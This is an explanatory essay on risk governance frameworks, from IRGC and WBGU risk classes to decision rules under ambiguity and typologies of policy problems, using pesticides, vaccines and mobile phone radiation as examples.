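# Risk governance frameworks that separate complex, uncertain and ambiguous risks

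## Risk estimates, precaution and the two councils

Risk governance covers the rules, institutions and habits through which a society decides what to do about hazards: which pesticides to license, how high to build a dike, whether farmers may plant a genetically modified crop. Since the late 1990s, expert bodies have published frameworks for choosing how to make these decisions. The frameworks sort risks by how much is known about them and how far people agree on them. They recommend routine rules where the facts are clear and undisputed, expert analysis where causes are complex, precaution where knowledge is missing, and public deliberation where people disagree about meaning or values. The International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), a Swiss foundation, published the best-known framework in 2005 and revised it in 2017. That framework grew out of a 1998 report by the German Advisory Council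 on Global Change (WBGU, from its German name).

### Expected loss

Most risk analysis starts by multiplying the probability of a harmful event by the damage it would do. The result is the expected loss, which is the average damage over a long run of identical cases. Suppose one hazard has a 1 in 10 chance of killing 100 people, and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 100,000. The expected loss is ten deaths for each, since 0.1 × 100 = 10 and 0.0001 × 100,000 = 10. A decision-maker who considered only expected loss would pay the same to eliminate either hazard.

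Few people would, and many regulators do not reason like that. In the Netherlands, officials compare the risks from chemical plants and similar sites with a limit line, which gives the highest annual probability they will normally accept of an accident that kills *n* or more people. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an online engineering textbook, gives the formula for such a line as a constant divided by *n* raised to some power. With a power of 1 the line is neutral, and an accident with ten times the deaths need only be ten times rarer. The Dutch line uses a power of 2, so ten times the deaths must be a hundred times rarer. In the example, the larger accident kills 100,000 people instead of 100, so it would have to be a million times rarer, but it is only a thousand times rarer.

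A Dutch advisory committee on flood defences reached a similar preference by a different method. It proposed a national ceiling on the sum of expected deaths per year and three times the standard deviation, which measures how much the death toll varies around its average. For a hazard that kills either *N* people or nobody, with probability *p*, the standard deviation is *N* times the square root of *p*(1 − *p*). If the chances in the example are annual, the standard deviation is 30 for the 100-death hazard and about 1,000 for the 100,000-death hazard. The sum is then 10 + 90 = 100 for the first and about 10 + 3,000 = 3,010 for the second. The committee's ceiling is 100, which it raises for activities people choose and lowers for dangers that others impose on them. Without these adjustments, the 100-death hazard is exactly at the ceiling and therefore acceptable, while the 100,000-death hazard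 is about 30 times the ceiling.

Part of the explanation is dread. Psychologists who study risk perception have found that the potential for catastrophe explains much of how threatening a hazard seems, and TU Delft gives public aversion to large death tolls as the motive for the steeper line. Another part is that estimates for rare events are harder to check. A few decades of records will show whether a 1 in 10 annual chance is about right, but nobody can check a 1 in 10,000 chance that way. That figure depends on a model, and the modellers may have left something out.

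Regulators disagree about whether to give large accidents extra weight. In *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, its since-withdrawn guidance for assessors of major chemical sites, Britain's Health and Safety Executive preferred to use unweighted expected deaths because recent research had questioned the extra weight. But the Danish EPA's (2009) review of European practice found a rough consensus on the Dutch hundredfold rule. Two inspectors could therefore agree on every probability at a plant and still disagree about whether it was safe enough. Better measurements would not resolve this disagreement, which is about how much worse one large accident is than many small ones.

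Expected loss also leaves out who bears the risk and whether they chose it. The Dutch flood committee proposed limits on an individual's annual chance of death, ranging from 1 in 100 for mountain climbing to 1 in a million for a factory that doesn't benefit the people it endangers.

In *Prometheus Unbound*, a working paper that develops the WBGU's approach, Klinke and Renn (1999) consider the simple product good enough for what they call the normal area, which covers risks that science understands well, with little statistical uncertainty and no great potential for catastrophe. There they recommend weighing risks against benefits in the ordinary way. Outside that area, where estimates are unreliable and the damage may be global or irreversible, they think a straightforward balance of risk and benefit is inadequate and risk aversion is entirely appropriate. Much of what the later frameworks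 prescribe follows from this distinction.

### Assessment and management

Regulators usually divide their work into risk assessment and risk management. Assessment covers the factual questions of what can go wrong, how likely it is, how bad it would be and how sure anyone can be of the answers. Management is deciding what to do about it. For example, a toxicologist assesses a risk by estimating that a solvent will cause one extra cancer in every 100,000 exposed workers, and a minister manages it by deciding that this is too many and lowering the permitted dose.

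The classic statement of the division between risk assessment and risk management is a 1983 report by the US National Research Council, which asked federal agencies to keep the two activities distinct in concept but did not ask for separate organisations. IRGC (2017) goes further and recommends a clear separation of responsibilities, so that assessors stay objective and managers stay accountable. It still brings both groups together at the start, to frame the problem, and again later, to judge how serious the risk is. Separating the roles makes it harder for a minister to pressure scientists into producing a convenient number, and for scientists to present a preference as a finding.

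Value judgements still enter the risk assessment. The assessor's seemingly technical choice between reporting expected deaths and expected deaths plus three standard deviations settles in advance how much a catastrophe counts. Klinke and Renn make the general point that risk "always comprises a normative concept", since it concerns consequences that people do not want. The estimate also does not settle the decision on its own. Under the Dutch policy, as TU Delft describes it, the authorities have to justify their decision even when a plant stays below the limit line.

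Disagreement among the assessors is a harder problem. The division between assessment and management works best when scientists give the manager one estimate, perhaps with a margin of error. If they give three estimates based on incompatible models, the manager must first decide which one to rely on, and that decision is partly scientific and partly political.

### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is one response to missing or disputed knowledge. Its best-known form, which governments adopted in the Rio Declaration at the United Nations' Earth Summit of 1992, holds that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. The principle addresses cases where harm is slow to appear and a regulator who may act only on proof may get that proof too late for it to be of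 use. Klinke and Renn give the example of persistent organic pollutants, which spread widely, last for a very long time and are nearly impossible to recover. A stricter version of the principle reverses the burden of proof, so that whoever wants to introduce a substance or technology must first show that it is safe.

The standard objection to the precautionary principle is that, read literally, it forbids every option, because almost any course of action, including inaction, carries some uncertain threat of serious harm. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has pressed this objection hardest. A government that bans a pesticide risks a failed harvest, and one that closes its nuclear plants may burn more coal. Morgan, Florin and colleagues (2025), in *The International Risk Governance Council*, quote an example from a 2016 conference report on driverless cars. Some people will insist on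 cars that never cause an accident, but while the public waits for such cars, human drivers will continue to kill people at the usual rate. The conference report suggested allowing driverless cars on the road once they were somewhat safer than human drivers, and arguably a little before that, since early use would speed up learning.

Defenders of the principle reply that it allows a regulator to act before there is proof but does not require a ban. The European Commission took this position in 2000, stating that precautionary measures should be proportionate to the level of protection sought, take account of costs and benefits, and stay open to revision as evidence comes in. Options between doing nothing and prohibition include monitoring, contained trials, limits on scale and stricter liability. IRGC takes much the same view of synthetic biology, the design of organisms or biological parts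 that do not exist in nature. It holds that regulators should seek a balance between the possible benefits and the threats rather than simply prohibit or restrict whatever is uncertain.

This answers the literal reading well enough, but a measure can only be proportionate to something, and precaution is for cases in which nobody can say how large the harm might be. Regulators must then work from other features of the hazard. They can often judge whether damage would be reversible, how far it would spread and how long it would last, even without a probability for it. The WBGU based its classification partly on such features.

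### Two advisory bodies and Ortwin Renn

According to the German Federal Environment Ministry's profile, *German Advisory Council on Global Change (WBGU)*, Germany's environment and research ministries jointly founded the council in 1992. It is an independent body of nine scientists from different disciplines. According to WBGU's *Mission*, its task is to publish reports that analyse global environmental and development problems, warn of new ones and recommend action. Governments do not have to follow its recommendations. The council is still active, and *Scientific Policy Advice* (Gundelach and Blum, 2025) shows its membership for 2024 to 2028.

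WBGU's 1998 report *World in Transition* sorts global environmental risks into six classes, with names from Greek myth, and then assigns methods of assessment and management to each class. WBGU also proposed a United Nations panel on risk assessment and a set of environmental liability funds. It conceded that no policy could guard against every global risk, because exploiting an opportunity always involves some risk.

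Morgan and colleagues trace the IRGC to informal talks among business, government and academic leaders at a forum in Engelberg, Switzerland, around the turn of the century. They write as insiders, since they include the chairman of the IRGC's scientific council, its last managing director and Renn. The Swiss State Secretariat for Education and Research, whose head, Charles Kleiber, was a driving force, decided to establish the body in 2003. It began as a free-standing foundation in Geneva, funded by the Swiss government, the insurer Swiss Re, the French utility EDF and other firms, with cash or in-kind support from Austria, the United States, China and South Korea. In 2012 it moved to EPFL, the federal technical university in Lausanne, which from then on supplied most of its funds.

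Like the WBGU, the IRGC could only advise. It convened experts and published reports, and it had to be cautious even about what it published. When a group prepared a 2010 paper on cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, the IRGC's board found the subject too controversial for an official publication, and the paper appeared under its authors' names instead.

The IRGC no longer exists. According to IRGC, the Lausanne centre closed in 2023 because its managing director retired. Morgan and colleagues add that the centre, half university unit and half think tank, had struggled to find further funding and had explored merging with other Swiss bodies. The foundation has since closed too. Its assets went to the Paul Scherrer Institute, a Swiss research centre, and its website remains online as an archive. The 2017 text is therefore likely to remain the last official version of the framework.

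Ortwin Renn, a German sociologist of risk, was a member of the WBGU when it wrote the 1998 report. Klinke and Renn state in a footnote that they were chiefly responsible for the report's classification and management strategies. A few years later, at the University of Stuttgart, Renn led the team that wrote the IRGC framework. The two schemes are therefore largely one line of thought, which Renn and his colleagues revised over two decades, and their similarity does not show that separate groups of experts reached the same conclusion.

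### Four classes and a disputed technology

The IRGC framework has four governance classes. A simple risk has well-understood causes and an uncontroversial remedy, as with car accidents and seat belts. A complex risk has many possible causes that are hard to trace and quantify, as with the failure of a large electricity grid. With an uncertain risk, scientific knowledge, or confidence in it, is still lacking after analysis, as when a new organism is released before its effects have been fully assessed. With an ambiguous risk, people can legitimately disagree about what the evidence means or whether the danger is tolerable, as Europeans have over genetically modified crops. IRGC adds that most real risks combine several of these traits, and that a risk can change character over time.

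Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The same general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and plan a piece of research, unlike a system built for one job, such as reading X-rays. The models that count as frontier AI change as developers release stronger ones.

Experts disagree widely about how dangerous these models are, and also about what kind of risk they pose. An engineer may see a complex risk, difficult but open to testing and measurement, and want technical specialists to handle it. A colleague may see an uncertain risk, whose harm nobody can yet estimate, and want containment and small steps. Someone else may see an ambiguous risk, where the main dispute is over who gains, who loses and who gets a say, and think a panel of specialists is the wrong body to settle it. Each view implies a different procedure and puts different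 people in charge, so whoever classifies the risk largely determines who makes the decisions about it. This leaves open what a decision-maker should do when experts disagree about the classification.

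## Unknown probabilities: what decision theorists call ambiguity

When experts give incompatible estimates of the same risk, nobody can work out a single expected loss. Economists have argued about such cases for a century and still use terms from the American economist Frank Knight. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" for chances that people can measure, by calculation or from past records, and "uncertainty" for chances they cannot.

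A fire insurer faces what Knight called risk. It groups thousands of similar houses, and although nobody knows which ones will burn, about the same number do each year. Knight considered a chance of this kind "not in effect an uncertainty at all". A manufacturer launching a new product has to rely on judgement, because its situation is close to unique and there is no group of similar cases to draw on. Yet Knight conceded that this difference does not affect what people do in a single case considered alone. They turn their opinion into odds, such as three chances in ten, and treat those odds like any other probability.

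The American statistician Leonard Savage formally defended this habit in 1954. He set out axioms, which are conditions that consistent choices should meet. He then proved that anyone whose choices meet them acts as if they had a probability for every event and chose the option with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and an option's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

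Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, object that Savage's axioms require people to adopt a probability but don't specify which one. They give the example of John and Lisa, two 70-year-old smokers who look up their chances of heart disease on five medical websites. John's chance over the next ten years ranges from 25% to 53%, and Lisa's from 11% to 27%, even though the calculators use data from large numbers of patients. There are far fewer past cases from which to estimate probabilities for global warming or a financial crisis.

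### Ellsberg's urn

*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes choices that many reasonable people make and that violate Savage's axioms. In one example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in a proportion the player doesn't know. The player bets on the colour of one ball drawn from the urn. In the version on EconPort, a teaching site for experimental economics, a correct bet wins $100.

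The player first chooses between a bet on red and a bet on black. Many people take red, because they know that 30 balls are red, while the number of black ones could be anything from 0 to 60. The player then chooses between a bet that wins on red or yellow and a bet that wins on black or yellow. Now many people take black or yellow, which they know covers 60 balls. If these players had a probability *P* for each colour, their two choices would mean:

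*P*(red) > *P*(black)

*P*(black) + *P*(yellow) > *P*(red) + *P*(yellow), and therefore *P*(black) > *P*(red)

No set of probabilities satisfies both lines. Ellsberg described the players' behaviour as deliberate and orderly. He thought they acted as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their own best estimates implied, without actually expecting the worst.

Researchers disagree about how common the pattern is. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) call it ubiquitous in the real world, but Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve, in *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, found it only as a secondary effect in their own experiment. Some studies have found the opposite preference when people stand to lose money rather than win it, which matters for risk regulation because it is mostly about losses.

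A follower of Savage can also argue that the player has no reason to avoid the unknown colours. If she tosses a fair coin to choose between black and yellow, her chance of winning is half of 60/90, or one in three, the same as the chance of drawing red. Gilboa and Marinacci answer that this works only because the puzzle is symmetrical. Someone who wonders whether the world will warm by four degrees can't assume that yes and no are equally likely, and can't toss a coin to get a known chance. They argue that in most real problems people know too much to treat all the possibilities alike, but not enough to settle on one probability.

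Ellsberg called a situation ambiguous when its possible outcomes are known but no single probability can be assigned to each. Economists now call this either "ambiguity" or "Knightian uncertainty". Of the IRGC's four governance classes, "uncertain" is the closest match. The IRGC uses "ambiguous" for a different kind of risk.

### Two experts and one licence

In 1989 Gilboa and Schmeidler published a rule, maxmin expected utility, for people who have several candidate probabilities and no way to choose among them. The decision-maker collects the candidates in a set *C*, works out the expected utility of each option under every candidate, and scores the option by the lowest result. In symbols, the value of an option *f* is

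*V*(*f*) = min { E[*u*(*f*) | *P*] : *P* ∈ *C* }

where *u* is utility and E[*u*(*f*) | *P*] is the expected utility of *f* if *P* is the right probability. The decision-maker then picks the option with the highest score. In Ellsberg's urn, the worst case for red is a chance of 1/3 and for black it is 0, so red wins the first choice. The worst case for black or yellow is 2/3 and for red or yellow it is 1/3, so black or yellow wins the second.

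Suppose a regulator must license or refuse a new pesticide. Refusal has a utility of 0. A licence has a utility of 10 if the pesticide is harmless and −90 if it wipes out the local bees. If the probability of harm is *p*, the expected utility of a licence is 10 − 100*p*. One expert puts *p* at 2%, which makes the expected utility 8, and another puts it at 12%, which makes it −2. A regulator who follows the maxmin rule compares the lower of these values, −2, with the 0 from refusal, and refuses the licence.

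A regulator who weighted the two experts equally would get an average score of 3 and grant the licence. The average would fall below zero only if she gave the pessimist more than four times the optimist's weight. The maxmin rule does not use weights. If ninety-nine experts said 2% and one said 12%, the rule would still score the licence at −2, as long as the regulator kept the 12% estimate in the set. Gilboa and Marinacci admit that this can look "almost paranoid".

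Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed a rule that does use weights. The regulator gives each candidate probability a weight μ according to how plausible she finds it. Before she takes the weighted average, she passes each expected utility through a function φ, which can make a bad result count for more than an equally large good one:

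*V*(*f*) = Σ μ(*P*) × φ(E[*u*(*f*) | *P*])

A common choice is φ(*x*) = −e^(−α*x*)/α, where a larger α means more caution. With equal weights and α = 0.1, the two estimates for the licence, 8 and −2, become about −4.5 and −12.2. Their average is about −8.4, which is higher than the −10 for refusal, so the regulator grants the licence. With α = 0.5, the average is about −2.7, against −2 for refusal, so she refuses. She switches from granting to refusing when α is about 0.33. The rule approaches the plain average as α shrinks towards zero, and maxmin as α grows without limit.

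The smooth model therefore separates how much a regulator doubts the estimates from how much those doubts bother her. The drawback is that she has to put a number on her trust in each expert, which may be as hard as choosing a single probability. *Model and Predictive Uncertainty* (Denti and Pomatto, 2022) gives particular attention to a decision-maker who believes that enough data would eventually reveal the true probabilities. That belief is reasonable for a pesticide used on thousands of farms, but less so for a hazard that can strike only once. The value of α is a matter of attitude, much like the extra weight that Dutch officials give to large accidents, so no experiment on bees can supply it.

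### Changing plans and refusing information

The main objection to all these rules concerns decisions people make in stages. In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) argue that anyone who defends Ellsberg's choices as rational must also defend behaviour that most economists would find absurd. Their example uses an urn with 120 balls, but the argument also works with 90.

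Suppose a player wins $100 if the ball is yellow or one other colour, red or black, which she may choose after the draw. Before the draw she prefers black, because black or yellow gives her a known 2/3 chance of winning, while red or yellow might give her only 1/3. The organiser then looks at the ball and tells her that it isn't yellow. If she revises each candidate probability in the standard way, the chance of red is now between 1/3 and 1, and the chance of black is between 0 and 2/3. Under the maxmin rule, she now chooses red and abandons her plan to choose black.

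If she foresees this, she would rather not hear whether the ball is yellow. Hearing it would leave her with red or yellow, which she values at $33 in the worst case, while her original plan was worth $67. She would pay up to about $33 to avoid finding out. If she doesn't foresee it, she may pay a small fee to hold black or yellow, switch to red when she hears that the ball isn't yellow, and so end up with red or yellow, which she could have had without the fee.

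She could also stick to her original plan, but then money she has already spent affects her choice. Suppose that yellow pays only if she has bought it as an extra. If she has bought it, she sticks to black, and otherwise she chooses red. Once she knows that the ball isn't yellow, the two situations differ only in what she paid earlier. Someone with a single probability for each colour has none of these problems. Al-Najjar and Weinstein suspect that Ellsberg's players are following a habit that serves them well in ordinary life, where the person offering a bet may have rigged the odds, even though nobody has rigged this urn.

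Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, replies that these results are trade-offs that arise naturally when probabilities are unknown. In the urn, the news about yellow does leave the player worse off, because it breaks up the only combination of colours whose probability she knew. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, answer the charge of irrationality by arguing that any choice of probability is arbitrary without information, and that it is more rational to admit this than to pretend otherwise.

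Gilboa and Marinacci also describe a technical repair. Maxmin choices stay consistent over time if the set *C* contains every combination of a candidate probability for the first piece of news with a candidate probability for what follows it. In the urn example, the enlarged set contains chances of red from 1/9 to 1, although the player knows that the chance is 1/3. She would now prefer to bet on red or yellow from the start, which makes her consistent, but she no longer makes the choice that the rule was meant to explain.

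The objection is therefore a real limit on these rules, especially for an agency that licenses a product in steps and runs a trial between steps. Few agencies could defend turning down a free study because its results might upset their plan. The objection has much less force for a single decision that must be made on existing evidence.

### Disputed outcomes

Both rules let the probabilities vary, but they take the outcomes and their utilities as given. In the pesticide example, the regulator already had the figures of 10 and −90. If a farmer puts the loss of the bees at −40, the licence is worth 4 even on the pessimist's estimate, and a regulator following the maxmin rule would grant it. If a beekeeper puts the loss at −990, the licence is worth −10 even on the optimist's estimate. Neither rule can resolve this disagreement between the farmer and the beekeeper, which matters more here than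 the one between the experts.

The regulator cannot take the worst case over people's values, as it can over their probabilities, until somebody makes the political or ethical decision of how much each person's loss counts. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem fixes a person's utilities only up to the choice of a zero and a unit, much as temperature can be in Celsius or Fahrenheit, so there is no common unit in which to compare the farmer's −40 with the beekeeper's −990.

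Ambiguity in the IRGC's governance sense begins with disputes like this one. In *Ambiguity in Risk Assessment*, Johansen and Rausand compare this sense with the decision theorists'. They quote Andy Stirling, a policy scholar with his own matrix of kinds of incomplete knowledge, for whom ambiguity concerns the outcomes rather than the probabilities. Johansen and Rausand criticise both senses. They argue that the decision theorists' definitions presuppose a true probability that someone might or might not know, and so lose their meaning if probability is only a judgement. That is less of a problem for the maxmin rule, which needs only a set of probabilities that the decision-maker takes seriously. They also object that the governance sense covers disagreement over finished results but misses the disagreement that enters earlier, when analysts decide what to study.

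Either kind of ambiguity can occur without the other. A vaccine might paralyse one child in every million. Doctors know this rate from hundreds of millions of doses, and nobody contests it. Parents may still disagree about whether a government should make the vaccine compulsory, because a few healthy children would be paralysed so that many others escape the disease. This case involves no decision-theoretic ambiguity, because the set *C* has only one member and the maxmin rule therefore reduces to ordinary expected utility. More research on side effects would not bring the parents closer to agreement.

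Suppose the manufacturer changes the formula. Some experts expect one case of paralysis in ten million doses, and others expect one in fifty thousand. This time the parents agree that compulsion is fair if the rate is below one in a million and unacceptable if it is above. Because they don't disagree about values, a public debate about fairness would add nothing. The government needs a larger trial or, if it can't wait for one, a decision rule such as maxmin.

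In practice the two are harder to separate, because someone has to decide whose estimates belong in *C*. Gilboa and Marinacci point out that a small set may reflect either good information or a bold temperament, and that an observer can't tell which from a person's choices. A campaigner who wants the vaccine withdrawn will insist on including the most pessimistic expert, while a manufacturer will say that expert is not credible. They may appear to be arguing about evidence when they actually disagree about how much danger is acceptable.

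## Sorting policy problems by agreement on facts and values

In 1959 the sociologist James Thompson and the anthropologist Arthur Tuden published a way to distinguish arguments about evidence from arguments about values, and to match each with a way of deciding. They asked whether the members of a group facing a decision agree on what causes what, and whether they agree on which outcomes they prefer.

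If the members of a group agree on both facts and values, specialists in a bureaucracy can make the decision by computation. If they want the same outcome but disagree about how to reach it, they should pool their judgement and let the majority decide. If they know what each option would do but want different things, their representatives should bargain until they reach a compromise. If they agree on neither, Thompson and Tuden could suggest only inspiration, perhaps from a leader with a new idea.

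Robert Hoppe's *The social and political construction of public policy problems* credits them with the typology and lists later users in fields from business management to science studies. The version closest to risk regulation is in *Risk and Culture* (1982), by the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. They observed that nobody can calculate the total risk they face, and asked how people choose which dangers to guard against. Their table crosses knowledge, which is certain or uncertain, with consent, which is complete or contested. When knowledge is certain and consent is complete, the solution is calculation. If only knowledge is uncertain, the solution is research, and if only consent is contested, it is coercion or discussion. The table has a question mark where knowledge is uncertain and consent is contested.

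Hoppe and Matthijs Hisschemöller published their own version in 1995, with advice for that last cell. They call a problem structured if people agree on the values at stake and on the relevant knowledge, as with paving roads or supplying clean water. Officials can then apply standard rules. With traffic safety or obesity, people share a goal but doubt the means, so the parties negotiate, often over who will pay for measures that might not work. With abortion in the Netherlands, people disagreed about values rather than means. Hoppe recounts that doctors already had a new and fully safe technique when the issue reached the political agenda. The Dutch argued first about whether abortion was permissible at all, and later about the conditions. For such problems, Hoppe and Hisschemöller advise accommodation, in which the sides find terms that each can accept.

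A problem is unstructured if people agree on neither knowledge nor values, as with plans for Dutch nuclear power plants in the 1980s. For such problems, Hisschemöller and Hoppe recommend learning, in which people with different views work out together what the problem is before anyone proposes a solution. The scientist's role also depends on the type of problem. In *The Complexity of Environmental Problems*, a chapter for university students, Tuinstra and de Wit describe this role as solving structured problems, advocating solutions when people agree only on the goal, mediating when they agree only on the knowledge, and recognising problems when they agree on neither.

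Hoppe expects governments to avoid the last cell if they can. A minister who calls a problem technical can hand it to experts and limit the options to those the ministry already knows how to carry out. But she may then solve a problem that the people affected don't recognise as theirs, and the dispute may harden.

### Wicked problems and post-normal science

In a 1973 article, Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and planning at Berkeley, distinguished tame problems, which scientists and engineers can define and solve, from wicked ones, which nobody can define without already favouring some solution. For example, someone who blames street crime on too few police officers will want to hire more, while someone who blames it on unemployment will want to create jobs. Neither can say when the problem will be solved. Nor can they compare policies under the same conditions, because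 each attempt changes the city.

Rittel and Webber listed ten such properties. They proposed argument among the people affected as an alternative to expert planning, but gave few instructions for conducting it. They used "wicked" to mean tricky or vicious, as in a vicious circle, not immoral.

In 1993, the philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz placed problems on a scale instead of dividing them into two opposites. One axis of their diagram is the uncertainty of the system under study, and the other is the decision stakes, meaning the costs, benefits and values that depend on the choice. If both are low, ordinary applied science is enough. If either is moderate, the decision also needs professional judgement, such as a surgeon uses when a patient doesn't match the textbook. If either is high, the problem belongs to what they called post-normal science, in which scientists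 can no longer check the quality of the evidence on their own. They proposed that an "extended peer community", including residents, patients, workers and anyone else with a stake, help check it.

Thompson and Tuden's scheme leaves even a problem with enormous stakes to specialists as long as everyone agrees about causes and goals, whereas Funtowicz and Ravetz's rule brings in outsiders whenever the stakes are high.

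### Stirling's matrix

Andy Stirling's matrix sorts problems by how confident people are in their knowledge of the likelihoods and of the possible outcomes. It has no separate axis for values.

| Cell | Likelihoods | Outcomes | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Well understood | Well understood | Risk assessment, cost-benefit analysis |
| Uncertainty | In doubt | Well understood | Scenarios, ranges in place of single figures, sensitivity tests, explicit decision rules |
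| Ambiguity | Well understood | In dispute | Multicriteria mapping, scenario workshops, public deliberation |
| Ignorance | In doubt | In doubt | Monitoring, reversible and flexible commitments, a diversity of options |

A sensitivity test changes an assumption to see whether the conclusion changes. In multicriteria mapping, each participant chooses their own criteria, scores the options against them and weights the criteria. Researchers then compare the rankings. Stirling's "uncertainty" includes what decision theorists call ambiguity, because the decision rules include maxmin.

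Stirling's own "ambiguity" is close to the IRGC's governance sense. *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience* (Stirling, 2012) points out that it can persist after the event, when likelihoods no longer matter. People may know exactly what a new crop did to a farming region and still disagree about whether the result was harm. They may also be asking different questions that can have different answers: whether a product is no worse than those already on sale, whether it is the safest available, and whether it is needed at all.

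Even specialists confuse "ambiguity" with "uncertainty". *Toward a Commonly Shared Public Policy Perspective for Analyzing Risk Coping Strategies* (Li, Taeihagh and colleagues, 2020) summarises Stirling's matrix by defining both terms as agreement on outcomes without knowledge of their probabilities. Klinke, who worked with Renn on the WBGU's classification, co-wrote the paper.

Ignorance is the cell where the decision rules of the previous section don't work. A regulator who applies maxmin needs a list of outcomes, and the worst one may not be on it. Halogenated hydrocarbons, which include gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, seemed harmless because they were inert, and their effect on the ozone layer came as a surprise. Stirling therefore recommends asking how easily society could reverse a choice, and keeping several technologies going at once. This is hard because industries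 commit to one design, as they did with the light-water nuclear reactor, and the alternatives lose their funding.

### The case against a single answer

*Keep it complex* (Stirling, *Nature*, 2010) argues that experts who advise governments treat too many problems as if they belonged in the risk cell, and that committees spend hours negotiating one interpretation when they could report several and explain why they differ. Stirling calls the alternative "plural and conditional" advice. It is plural because it gives more than one reasonable reading of the evidence, and conditional because it states the assumptions and values behind each reading.

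His best evidence comes from 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies. Many of them gave tiny margins of error or none, so an official who read only one would have thought the matter nearly settled. Yet the results of equally authoritative studies differed by many orders of magnitude, and the ranges overlapped so much that a government could cite them to support almost any ranking of the technologies.

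Stirling also appeals to what he calls Nobel-winning work in rational choice. The best-known result in that field is Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions in every case. Stirling concludes that a definitive science-based decision under ambiguity is a contradiction in terms. This goes too far, because Arrow's theorem shows only that no rule is guaranteed to meet the conditions. In a particular case, people's rankings may still agree closely enough for the evidence to settle the decision.

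In 1999 the consumer goods company Unilever funded Stirling and colleagues to map how leading science advisers judged genetically modified crops. Civil servants made the usual complaint about such advice, telling Stirling the results would be "absolutely no use" in practice, but the cabinet minister responsible, Mo Mowlam, welcomed them. Stirling also cites the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, which votes to set one interest rate but publishes its members' differing recommendations and their reasons.

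These cases show that a government can still act when experts openly disagree. They give weaker support to Stirling's other claim, that politicians find it easier to manipulate a single answer than a range of answers. A minister given several respectable interpretations can pick the one that suits her. Stirling replies that the public would at least see her choose, and could hold her responsible for the choice instead of blaming the science. He offers this as his own experience of advisory committees, and concedes that plural advice can still be influenced by pressure.

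### One risk, six answers

Mobile phone radiation is a good test of these schemes because in 2000 the British government had an unusually careful statement of what scientists did and did not know. The statement came from an expert group that the government had set up in 1999 under the biologist William Stewart. *The Precautionary Principle in the Context of Mobile Phone and Base Station Radiofrequency Exposures* (2009) recounts that the group reviewed the research and consulted the public. The group concluded that, on the balance of evidence, exposure below the existing guidelines did not harm the general population. But it also found evidence of possible biological effects below those levels, and would not declare the radiation entirely free of risk. It recommended a precautionary approach, which included discouraging children from making non-essential calls.

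The table applies each typology to Britain at that time.

| Typology | Reading of the case | Class | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson and Tuden | Causes in dispute, but everyone wants phones without tumours | Judgement | Let a majority of experts decide |
| Douglas and Wildavsky | Knowledge uncertain, and residents object to masts | Both lacking | None, only a question mark |
| Rittel and Webber | No agreed problem, since users, residents and operators each define it differently | Wicked | Argument among those affected |
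| Funtowicz and Ravetz | High stakes, with tens of millions of phones in use | Post-normal | Let outsiders help to check the evidence |
| Hisschemöller and Hoppe | Shared goal of protecting health, disputed evidence | Moderately structured | Negotiate |
| Stirling | Feared illnesses identifiable, likelihoods unknown | Uncertainty | Scenarios and explicit decision rules |

Thompson and Tuden's axes are almost the same as Douglas and Wildavsky's, but the advice is completely different because Douglas and Wildavsky replace "preferences" with "consent". A phone user and a woman who lives beside a mast agree in their preferences about outcomes, since neither wants to get cancer. But only the user chose the exposure, so consent is contested.

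Other entries depend on how one describes the case. A radio engineer who only has to keep a mast below a fixed exposure limit has a tame problem. In Stirling's matrix, the risk moves from uncertainty to ambiguity if people disagree about whether a measurable change in a cell counts as harm. It moves to ignorance if the worry is about an illness that nobody has thought to look for, and the advice is then to monitor and avoid irreversible commitments. The WBGU used electromagnetic fields as its stock example of the Medusa type, a risk that frightens people more than the evidence warrants.

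The choice of scheme also affects what happens to dissenters. *Different roles of electromagnetic field experts when giving policy advice* (2015) groups experts by how far they agree with a set of statements. One group, the 13 "early warners", rejected current policy and wanted extra precautions because they thought monitoring was not enough. The other three groups did not share this objection. If experts decided by majority, as Thompson and Tuden advise, the early warners could be outvoted. Under Stirling's approach, the government would receive their view and its assumptions in writing. The early warners wanted this, and agreed that experts should make their differences explicit.

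Clahsen, van Kamp and colleagues (2018) report in *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* that European countries also differ widely in how they regulate children's exposure to this radiation. They describe its risks as complex, uncertain and contested all at once, and suggest that countries may rely on different evidence, or on experts with different views of what is acceptable. A typology can help an investigator separate these explanations, though it can't show which country is right.

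### Boxes and degrees

Critics object that these schemes treat differences of degree as separate categories. Knowledge is rarely completely certain or completely uncertain, and agreement on a goal within a society may be 60% or 90%. Hoppe accepts this and calls his four classes ideal types, which simplify a problem to bring out some of its features. He acknowledges that many real problems are hybrids, that people classify the same problem differently, and that a classification may hold only for a time.

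Dutch flood defence shows how a policy problem can change class because values change, even when technical knowledge is no less certain. *Governing climate risks in the face of normative uncertainties* (Taebi, Kwakkel and Kermisch, 2020) describes how the Netherlands responded to the flood of 1953 by closing off bays and estuaries, as it had after the flood of 1916. Safety was the dominant goal and engineers knew how to achieve it, so in Hoppe's terms the problem was structured. By the early 1970s many people also wanted to protect the estuaries and the livelihoods that depended on them, and the plan to close the Eastern Scheldt reached deadlock. The eventual solution was a movable barrier that closes only when the sea threatens to flood the land, and it cost much more than a dam would have.

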